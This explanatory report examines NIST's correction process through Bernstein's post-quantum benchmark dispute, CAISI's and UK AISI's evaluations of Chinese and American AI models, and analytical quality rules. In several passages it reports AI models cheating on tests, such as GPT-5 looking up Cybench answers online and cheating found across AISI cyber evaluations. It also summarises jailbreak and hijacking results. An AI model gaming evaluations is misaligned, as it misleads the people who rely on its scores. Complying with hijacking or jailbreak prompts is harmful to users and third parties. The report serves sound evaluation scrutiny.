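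The chief of the division that published the information makes the first decision on a request, without a hearing. NIST tries to send a decision or a progress report within 60 days, half of OMB's 120-day limit. If the chief refuses, the requester has 30 days to appeal to the Associate Director for Laboratory Programs, who usually decides within another 60 days. That decision is final for the whole Commerce Department.

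NIST's publishing procedures also limit how it can correct its technical reports. An errata update can clear up an ambiguity but cannot change substantive technical information. If new data change the results, NIST has to issue a new revision.

### The Bernstein request

Daniel J. Bernstein, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, tested this process in 2025 with a complaint about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. NIST had spent years comparing algorithms that might become federal standards. Its *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) explained why NIST had chosen the HQC algorithm over the remaining candidates, including Classic McEliece.

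Bernstein belongs to the team behind Classic McEliece. He also helps run SUPERCOP, a project that measures the speed of cryptographic software, and he was suing NIST for records about the selection. He had plenty of reasons to look for mistakes, but his argument rests on measurements that others can repeat.

The dispute centred on one number in NIST's table of speeds, which listed one version of Classic McEliece as needing 114,189 thousand processor cycles to generate a key. Bernstein thought this was about four times too high. In April he asked for errata in a message to a public mailing list, titled *Classic McEliece*, and NIST replied that the figures accurately reflected the benchmarks it had cited.

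Bernstein then filed a formal request on 7 May. In *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, Bernstein (2025) argued that NIST had presented measurements of old second-round software as fourth-round results. NIST had copied the numbers from Open Quantum Safe, an outside project whose website warned by April 2024 that its measurements were out of date. He also complained that the table gave no uncertainties. NIST's uncertainty policy may not strictly apply to copied figures, but its guidelines require it to disclose the limitations and uncertainties of outside data.

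NIST (2025) denied the request on 4 August, after 89 days. It argued first that its internal reports are fundamental research communications and so fall outside the guidelines. It then answered four of Bernstein's points anyway:

- It had copied the number correctly, and he had challenged only one of 48 figures from that source.
- It was confident that the figures reflected the fourth-round version.
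- The website had added its warning after NIST collected the data.
- It had looked at SUPERCOP but preferred a source that covered the candidates consistently.

NIST added that a better figure for key generation would not, on its own, have changed its conclusions. The letter did not address his complaint about missing uncertainties.

Bernstein appealed five days later with a different explanation. Bernstein (2025), in *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, traced the number to liboqs, a software library from the Open Quantum Safe project. The library contains its own version of Classic McEliece, which is not the software that his team had submitted to NIST. He published the commands for his tests so that others could run them, and his appeal includes these figures for key generation:

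| Software | Processor | Thousands of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| liboqs, in the data NIST copied | Intel Cascade Lake | 114,189 |
| The team's submission, in its own documentation | Intel Haswell | 35,977 |
| The team's submission, measured by SUPERCOP | Intel Skylake | 31,314 |
| liboqs, in Bernstein's test | Intel Skylake | 126,298 |
| liboqs with the submission's sorting routine | Intel Skylake | About 40,000 |

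The three Skylake measurements are the most useful, because Bernstein made them on the same type of processor. They suggest that liboqs was about four times slower than the submission, mostly because of one sorting routine. So NIST seems to have been right to reject his original claim about second-round software, but wrong to say that the figure described the fourth-round submission.

Bernstein also found what looks like a copying error in NIST's figures for another algorithm, BIKE. NIST's table listed one operation as taking 1,428 thousand cycles, but in the source data 1,428 was the number of operations per second. The correct figure was about 1,751 thousand cycles. By his account, NIST had promptly fixed a different mistake in the same set of tables, so it was willing to correct some errors outside the formal process.

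Bernstein accused NIST of falsifying data, but his evidence doesn't establish that it did. The library's documentation listed the SUPERCOP version as an "ancestor" of its own code, and Bernstein himself suggested that NIST might have taken this to mean that the two were identical, which would be a careless mistake rather than a fabrication.

NIST rejected the appeal on 22 January 2026. It repeated that the report was outside the guidelines, stood by the figures from Open Quantum Safe and declined "to express any regret". It said the facts did not support his claim about slower software, but the decision describes no new test of either program. The appeal took 166 days. NIST blamed a 43-day government shutdown for the delay, but even without those days the appeal took about twice the usual 60.

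NIST has a better argument about the effect of the error. Its table put key generation for the smallest version of HQC at 105,000 cycles, so Classic McEliece would still have been roughly 300 times slower than HQC with Bernstein's figure. Bernstein replied that other people use the table too. An engineer who compares the published cycle count with the computing power available might wrongly conclude that Classic McEliece is too slow.

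NIST mostly defended itself by saying that it had copied the number faithfully, but Bernstein's complaint was that the number described different software. A similar mistake could easily occur in an AI evaluation, for example if a tester ran a modified copy of a model and reported the score as the original's. Five readers could check such a report against its sources and still miss the problem unless one of them looked at what the tester had run.

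Bernstein's request was not about AI. As of July 2026, NIST's list of correction requests had a heading for 2025 but none for 2026. That suggests nobody had formally challenged an AI evaluation in the first half of 2026, although NIST may have received a request that it had not yet posted.

### Where a CAISI evaluation might fit

NIST's guidelines don't mention CAISI, and NIST's March 2026 slides describe CAISI's evaluations without identifying who reviews them before publication. The analysis below is therefore based on the rules, not on NIST's stated position. It uses the example of a CAISI report on a Chinese model, such as one of DeepSeek's.

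The report seems to count as NIST's official view unless NIST makes clear that it is not, because the guidelines exclude opinions only in that case. CAISI publishes the report under NIST's name, as part of a program that the White House assigned to it, and the guidelines count as agency information anything that reflects the agency's policies or forms part of the support for them. The best argument against this reading is that staff scientists can publish findings without committing NIST to them, particularly if they call the work preliminary.

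NIST would probably treat a CAISI report in the same series as its cryptography report as a research communication. It treated the cryptography report that way even though that report explained an official choice between algorithms. CAISI's work also sounds like applied research, because CAISI designs tests, runs them and reports the results.

The best argument that an evaluation ordered by the White House and written to inform officials is not a research communication is that its purpose differs from that of ordinary research. NIST's treatment of economic impact studies supports this argument. The Editorial Review Board reviews the studies that NIST staff write, but the guidelines still cover them, so a document can go through the board without becoming a research communication. The guidelines also cover websites, which might help someone challenge an evaluation that CAISI had published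 only as a web page.

If the report is a research communication, the board has to review it, but outsiders can't use the correction process. If it isn't, outsiders can ask for a correction, but the guidelines might allow NIST to publish it after only a supervisor's review. According to NIST's older summary, the board reviews all official writing. If that rule still applies, the board would have to review the report in either case.

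**Is it a principal basis for a federal decision?** The strongest example would be an agency removing a Chinese model from its systems mainly because CAISI found that attackers could easily hijack it. CAISI's work for GSA could also lead to purchasing decisions that depend heavily on its tests.

The strongest argument for answering no is that officials often have other reasons to avoid Chinese models. CAISI also shares findings directly with national security agencies. Under the guidelines, this sharing isn't publication, so an agency could rely on a confidential version while the public version played no part in its decision.

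For most CAISI reports, the answer probably depends on a decision that officials have not yet made. That makes NIST's blanket statement hard to defend. NIST could more accurately say that it doesn't expect its work to be influential but will check when another agency plans to rely on it. If a report did prove influential, it might qualify for the top tier of review, because NIST's definition of a scientific assessment includes technology assessments and several agencies are interested in CAISI's work.

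### Review of NIST's work as a whole

The NIST chapter of the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) doesn't mention CAISI. In it, NIST writes that its research already followed similar principles, and promises to add the nine tenets to its scientific integrity rules and staff training. It also expects that some tenets won't suit all of its work.

NIST plans to track at least four measures:

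- the share of its funding calls that discuss the tenets
- the number of agreements with outside organisations
- the share of peer-reviewed papers that are free to read and come with full data
- the number of scientific outputs on which it asked for outside comments

Only the third would make it much easier to check a result, and none of them measures whether results are correct. Elsewhere in the plan, the department mentions replication success rates, which would come closer to measuring that. The plan for NOAA, the department's ocean and weather agency, includes inventories of influential scientific information, but NIST's chapter has no equivalent.

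The department also paused its own scientific integrity order of January 2025, which required each bureau to have a scientific integrity officer. It expected to adopt a replacement by the end of that year.

NIST had recently changed its publication review to streamline many of its peer-review processes, so some details of the five-reader system may be out of date. *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy at NIST* (Fung, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey asking staff what they understand about the new policy and what they think of it. NIST also plans to look for slow points in the system. Neither would show whether faster review lets more mistakes through. NIST could test that by having outside experts check a sample of papers from before and after the change. Speed is a particular concern with CAISI's work, because CAISI describes its tests of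 Chinese models as "rapid-fire".

Outside experts review NIST's programs through the National Research Council, which has assessed its laboratories since 1959. An older NIST summary describes panels that covered half of the laboratories each year. The panels judge the technical quality of whole programs, so they could notice a group's weak methods but would not normally check each report.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology has a broader role, advising on the agency's policy, organisation, budget and programs. NIST staff presented CAISI's work to the committee on 27 March 2026. They asked members how to engage outside groups, which other areas of AI interested them, and how to speed up partnerships and recruitment. None of the prepared questions was about whether CAISI's reports were reliable or who should check them, though members could have raised this themselves.

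The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed NIST's scientific integrity program in 2019, before CAISI existed. NIST reports in a proposal for a staff survey that GAO called for more effort to educate employees about the scientific integrity policy. Unlike a person filing a correction request, GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI's internal records to find out who read each evaluation before release and whether anyone repeated the analysis.

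## Published US government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI. Outsiders can't see who checked them before release, but they can compare CAISI's claims with the supporting figures it published, and see how it reached particular conclusions and how much it let readers check. They can't tell from these evaluations how often CAISI gets things wrong, because CAISI chose which ones to publish. They also can't tell whether CAISI would be as sceptical of an American developer's claims, because all five are about Chinese models.

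| Published | Chinese models | Main American comparisons | Capability tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13 of the 19 benchmarks | DeepSeek behind on performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 8 benchmarks | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models |
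| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | 9 benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not named | ExploitBench and a simulated network attack | Well below the leading American models in cyber |

### The two evaluations of 2025

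CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation covered performance, cost, security and political content. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

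The differences in security were larger. In hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. iHLS reports that CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

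CAISI also searched its test records for cheating. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. If each case had counted as a whole task, removing all three would lower GPT-5's score by 7.5 points. That is less than its lead of about 34 points over V3.1, so the cheating doesn't change the conclusion. CAISI deserves some credit for publishing a finding unflattering to an American model.

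The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much shorter than the DeepSeek report and refers readers to it for methods (CAISI, 2025). It gives a table of scores without error margins. It warns against comparing the new censorship scores with the earlier ones, because CAISI had added questions. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

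CAISI's summary of Kimi is a little harsher than its table. CAISI describes the model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. But Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, one of the two cyber tests, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, though the two models tied on Cybench. Kimi also had the highest score of any model on one of the two maths tests, although its lead over GPT-5 was less than one question. CAISI leaves both the CVE-Bench result and the top maths score out of the summary. It is right that Kimi was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software engineering.

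### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The 2025 reports compared models one benchmark at a time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the benchmarks into a single measure of ability and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. For tests that require tools, it used the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, as the harness. This agent alternates between reasoning and acting. CAISI set a budget of 1 million weighted tokens on two of the benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, count at another 2%. For example, a run with 500,000 tokens of output, 1 million of new input and 13.5 million of total input uses 1 million weighted tokens.

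To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In CAISI's version the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

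If a model's ability equals the difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The further its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its probability of success gets to 1. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because the method also estimates difficulty, it can compare models given somewhat different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

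CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. That multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, and its chance of success is 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. The same gap looks quite different on harder and easier tasks:

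| V4 Pro's chance of success | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 112.5 | 99% |

It is easy to confuse odds with probability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points on a later CAISI chart as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. CAISI's claim is about the odds, and a model that already solves half its tasks can't become ten times as likely to solve them. (On the later scale, 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14 rather than 12.5, probably because CAISI had rounded the earlier conversion. The worked example still gives 93%.)

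To convert score differences into months, CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a trend line through each country's frontier models. V4 Pro's ability was level with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the American trend line was also roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. CAISI's table of scores omits GPT-5, so readers have to get its score from the chart.

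CAISI gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, but a rough one can be estimated. If GPT-5 was near 800 and the frontier reached 1260 about eight months later, the frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Chance variation in V4 Pro's score therefore affects the estimate very little, and the choice of tests affects it much more.

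### Three benchmarks make most of the difference

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999 points, so it disagreed with DeepSeek by about a factor of three in the odds.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
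| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
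| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro was at least 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, it beat Opus 4.6 on four and had a slightly higher average. DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6 therefore looks reasonable on those six, and CAISI's estimate of a much longer lag depends on the first three.

Those three benchmarks also carry much of the weight in the combined score. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, then did the same for the benchmarks within each area. Of these nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only one for cyber and ARC-AGI-2 the only one for abstract reasoning, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench gets a tenth, which brings the three to half the total, while the three maths tests share a fifth. The true shares may differ because the model was also fitted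 to other benchmarks. Equal weighting is sensible, but giving most of the weight to science and maths would produce a shorter lag from the same results.

CAISI stresses that its suite includes uncontaminated tests, and contamination of the public ones could explain the pattern. But the pattern could also come from a ceiling effect, since GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the six benchmarks where the two models were closer, which left little room for a gap. Or V4 Pro could be worse at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. The published scores don't separate these explanations, but new questions matched to the public ones could.

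The main criticism of the report is that outsiders can't check the results that matter most. CAISI built PortBench and hasn't released it, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the ARC-AGI-2 questions. The secrecy has a good reason, as with DualChem, but readers have to trust CAISI's scores unless an independent reviewer can inspect the tests privately.

CTF-Archive-Diamond has a different problem, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of its 285 challenges and used the item response model to estimate the overall score. This is legitimate if the challenges it ran were representative. CAISI marks the score as an estimate, but it doesn't disclose how many challenges it ran, how it chose them, or whether results from other subjects affected the estimate. The score was still an estimate two months later in the GLM-5.2 report, which gives no error margin for it.

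### CAISI's safeguards, and what others can reproduce

As one of several precautions against these problems, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. If readers believe CAISI made this commitment, it addresses the suspicion that the agency went looking for bad results. Publishing the list before testing began would have let readers confirm the commitment. The commitment also doesn't show that the set of benchmarks was fair.

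CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. This is useful, and many testers don't report doing it. However, GPQA is multiple-choice, and a model can answer such questions correctly but still have trouble with the tool-call format a harness requires. Two of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro had its largest deficits use tools, so reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores on a task with tools would have been a better check.

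The third safeguard is disclosure. CAISI reports the harness, budgets, hardware and prices it used. It also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. Because V4 Pro is open-weight, an outside group with enough computing power could repeat the public tests under much the same conditions.

NIST's reproducibility standard, though, concerns re-analysis of the data. The eight-month figure is based on the successes and failures of 35 models on every task, but CAISI published only averages for four models. Outsiders can therefore re-run part of the test but can't recalculate the figure. It may still meet the standard, since someone with the data could probably reproduce it. A spreadsheet of results by task, with the hidden questions identified only by number, would let outsiders try to reproduce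 it too.

CAISI's later figures show why this would help. Opus 4.8 and V4 Pro have the same scores and error margins on two of the maths tests in its table for GLM-5.2 (97.1 ± 1.2 on one and 95.7 ± 1.3 on the other). Identical scores can occur by chance on short tests where both models get nearly everything right, but somebody could also have copied scores into the wrong column. With the task results, a reader could find out which happened in minutes.

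The May report is fairly objective. CAISI presents DeepSeek's own claims alongside its findings, calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and reports that the model was cheap to use. The report's weakest point is that it gives "about 8 months" without a range, even though its own table shows how much the answer varies by subject.

### Cost comparisons with one American model

CAISI reached opposite conclusions about DeepSeek's costs in 2025 and 2026, each time relying on a single American model. In 2025 it found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says CAISI tried to match models of similar performance and acknowledged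 the limits of the comparison. But the heading on NIST's page was "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models."

In its cost comparison for V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI again generalised in its heading, this time in DeepSeek's favour, by writing that V4 Pro cost less than "other models of similar capability". Since CAISI made the same mistake in both directions, carelessness seems more likely than national bias.

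The calculation has other limits. It includes only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for. It excludes PortBench because CAISI's method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The comparison also depends on how people use the models. V4 Pro's price for new input was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its price for input it had already processed was about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's, which favours V4 Pro on long tasks where a model keeps rereading the same material.

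### Later reports and the promised method

In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future", as well as a detailed description of PortBench. The closest it has come to the fuller account is a one-page appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, NIST referred readers to "prior published reports" for the details, which suggests that CAISI considered the existing explanations sufficient.

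CAISI has only partly kept its promise. In the appendix, it adds that it fits separate models for overall and cyber ability and draws the trend lines only through frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. It also describes how it calculates the uncertainty around the lines. Elsewhere in the report, it names the older benchmarks used in the calculation. But it doesn't publish each task's difficulty, the data or the code, or explain how it estimated V4 Pro's cyber score. It describes PortBench in one short paragraph and kept the benchmark private.

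The GLM-5.2 report is otherwise better than the one on V4 Pro. It has error margins for nearly every score and covers security and safeguards as well as capability. CAISI also discloses that it used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gaps between most of the leading models in the table.

CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 are also too mixed to fit a simple political line. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. That test covered only one attack task. But GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit in CAISI's ten test cases.

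GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a model from December 2025, about six months before its own release, and its cyber ability matched that of a model four months older. Some of China's apparent progress in closing the eight-month gap could come from changes to CAISI's tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did poorly, and added ExploitBench.

The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to check. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the testers didn't name the American models they compared with K3. Those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for K3. Earlier that month, the best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report had been 57.2%, by Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7%. The unnamed models may have been newer, or the testers may have changed the set-up. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between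 the two reports, and NIST doesn't explain why. NIST does clearly label the K3 assessment preliminary and explain that K3's overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it comes only from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench.

The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. That is the right choice for comparing models, but an ordinary attacker would not have access to those versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may matter more for security than the average.

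### Other estimates of the gap

Other groups have measured the gap with their own tests, mostly in cyber. UK AISI tested V4 Pro on 70 narrow cyber evaluations and placed it between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus.) OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November, so this placement is reasonably consistent with CAISI's comparison to GPT-5. Overall, UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with the gap of six to ten months it had found in 2025. It warns that the narrowing doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

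Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Most recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months. These estimates concern different models and dates, so they can't confirm CAISI's figure exactly, but they make it look plausible and give little support to a gap of only two months in cyber.

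Sources disagree more about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap and contrasts it with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed roughly constant. In its written findings, CAISI describes a lead of roughly eight months and doesn't claim that it is growing. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so both could be accurate for the tests they cover.

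### The Commerce Secretary's statement

NIST's page about the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation presents a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before the detailed findings. He said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

"Trailing far behind" fairly describes the Cybench result and the security tests, but it poorly describes the results on general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0%, according to the table that CAISI published in December. The same table weakens the claim that American AI dominates, because V3.1 beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks and Opus 4 on three.

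Lutnick's claim about foreign AI goes further beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from any third country. NIST wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose" risks, which is much more cautious than calling foreign AI dangerous. CAISI was more cautious still in its disclaimers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged known limitations in its measurements, and denied asserting the superiority of any model "on any specific task or in general". That last disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the finding that the best American model won on almost every benchmark.

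CAISI's numbered findings mostly meet the standard of unbiased presentation in proper context, but Lutnick's statement does not. NIST published it as the introduction to a scientific result, without the disclaimers beside it. That placement is the problem, since a politician is entitled to draw political conclusions and readers can see that the words are his. NIST could argue that the page is a press release, which would probably exempt the statement from correction requests.

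CAISI's mission also includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards for advanced AI, which gives readers another reason to want the underlying data.

South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) broadened the findings further, opening with the claim that "Chinese models" in general lag behind. It also attributes the phrase "adversary AI" to the report, but on NIST's page it appears in Lutnick's statement. MeriTalk reversed the comparison in the cost finding and wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's costs about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54).

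By November 2026 the political message had also changed. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee named "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies were adopting Chinese models. The models had improved by then, but the committees also had more reason than Lutnick to describe them as strong, because they were arguing for measures to protect the American lead he had celebrated. A lag of several months can support either description, so officials who cite a lag should also give the tests and the date.

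## Quality rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the international network

The US information quality rules don't apply to UK AISI, even though it published the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with CAISI. British government analysts work from a manual called the AQuA Book. The European Union puts its main testing duties on AI developers but also gives its own officials the power to test models. Britain, the EU and the United States belong to an international network of testing bodies, which issued its first common guidance in July 2026.

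### The AQuA Book

The UK government published the first edition of the AQuA (Analytical Quality Assurance) Book in 2015, after Sir Nicholas Macpherson reviewed how departments checked their models. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (2025), is by the Government Analysis Function, a cross-government network of analysts. It applies to analysis that supports government decisions, including scientific and technical research. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the book appears to cover its evaluations. However, the book treats AI as a tool that analysts use and has no guidance on AI models as the subject of a test.

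Every piece of analysis involves four roles. The commissioner asks for the work and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs it, does it and checks it. The assurer reviews those checks, adds more where necessary and reports errors to the analyst. The approver scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer and signs it off. On a quick job one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. This rule has no exceptions, but a team can depart from much of the book's other advice if it gives a reason ("comply or explain").

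The assurer has to consider both verification, which checks that the analysis meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits the purpose it will be used for. For the Kimi K3 chart, verification might catch a bug in the scoring code, and validation would cover the caption's broad claim about cyber capability. NIST's reviewers may well consider validation too, but the AQuA Book makes it part of the assurer's job.

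The amount of checking depends on the harm an error could cause, the complexity and novelty of the method, and how heavily the decision relies on the result. Teams plot the likelihood of an error against its effect. They usually can't change the effect, so they add checks to make an error less likely. For simple work, a review by one suitable expert may be enough. Complex work may need external peer review even after many internal checks. If the risk is still high, the team should consider stopping the work, and a commissioner who goes ahead should fully understand the risk.

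Under the UK Government Analysis Function's criteria, as under OMB's principal basis test, a result that is only one part of a broad evidence base needs less checking. But the evidence base as a whole is still likely to need significant assurance, so there is less incentive than under the American test to list extra reasons for a decision. By the British criteria, a new kind of cyber evaluation that ministers might use in a security decision should get close to the maximum level of checking.

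At sign-off, the approver must review the evidence of the checks and be confident that the analysis is good enough and properly documented. An assurance statement describes the checks and the known limitations, and it should record when there was too little time for sufficient checks. Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models every year, but they can omit some for reasons such as national security or commercial interests. The book doesn't require them to publish the assurance statements, so a reader usually can't tell how thoroughly anyone checked a particular report.

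### What UK AISI discloses about its own checks

UK AISI doesn't seem to have published who reads its reports before release, or whether each evaluation has a named assurer and approver. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it described itself as an independent evaluator that kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It planned to publish only a selection of its results. It also gave developers feedback without warranting its accuracy, which is a normal legal precaution but odd given the AQuA Book's guidance on quality assurance.

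The institute has since become more open, releasing its Inspect software and writing about several of its quality checks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how its staff examined 6,390 records of test runs for problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. These checks matter because a model that fails when a tool breaks gets the same score as one that couldn't do the task. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its list of posts.

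Some of its research also goes through outside review. Its study of AI persuasion, for example, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. But journal review is slow, and officials want to know about a new model's cyber capabilities within days or weeks.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation

UK AISI's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was this kind of rapid work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a set of hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

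The post reports sample sizes fairly well. It gives the number of runs and the token budget behind each chart, and the simulation chart marks the point beyond which several older models have fewer runs. Above 10 million tokens, for instance, Opus 4.5 had 5 runs and Mythos Preview had 10. The chart also shows the range between each model's best and worst run.

Ten attempts are still very few. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60%, and the post doesn't report an interval. The result shows that the model can finish the simulation, but not how often it would.

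The same problem affects comparisons between versions. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The earlier version had finished it in 3 of 10, but if the two versions were equally capable and had 9 successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version's success in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, which the earlier one had been unable to complete, is better evidence of improvement.

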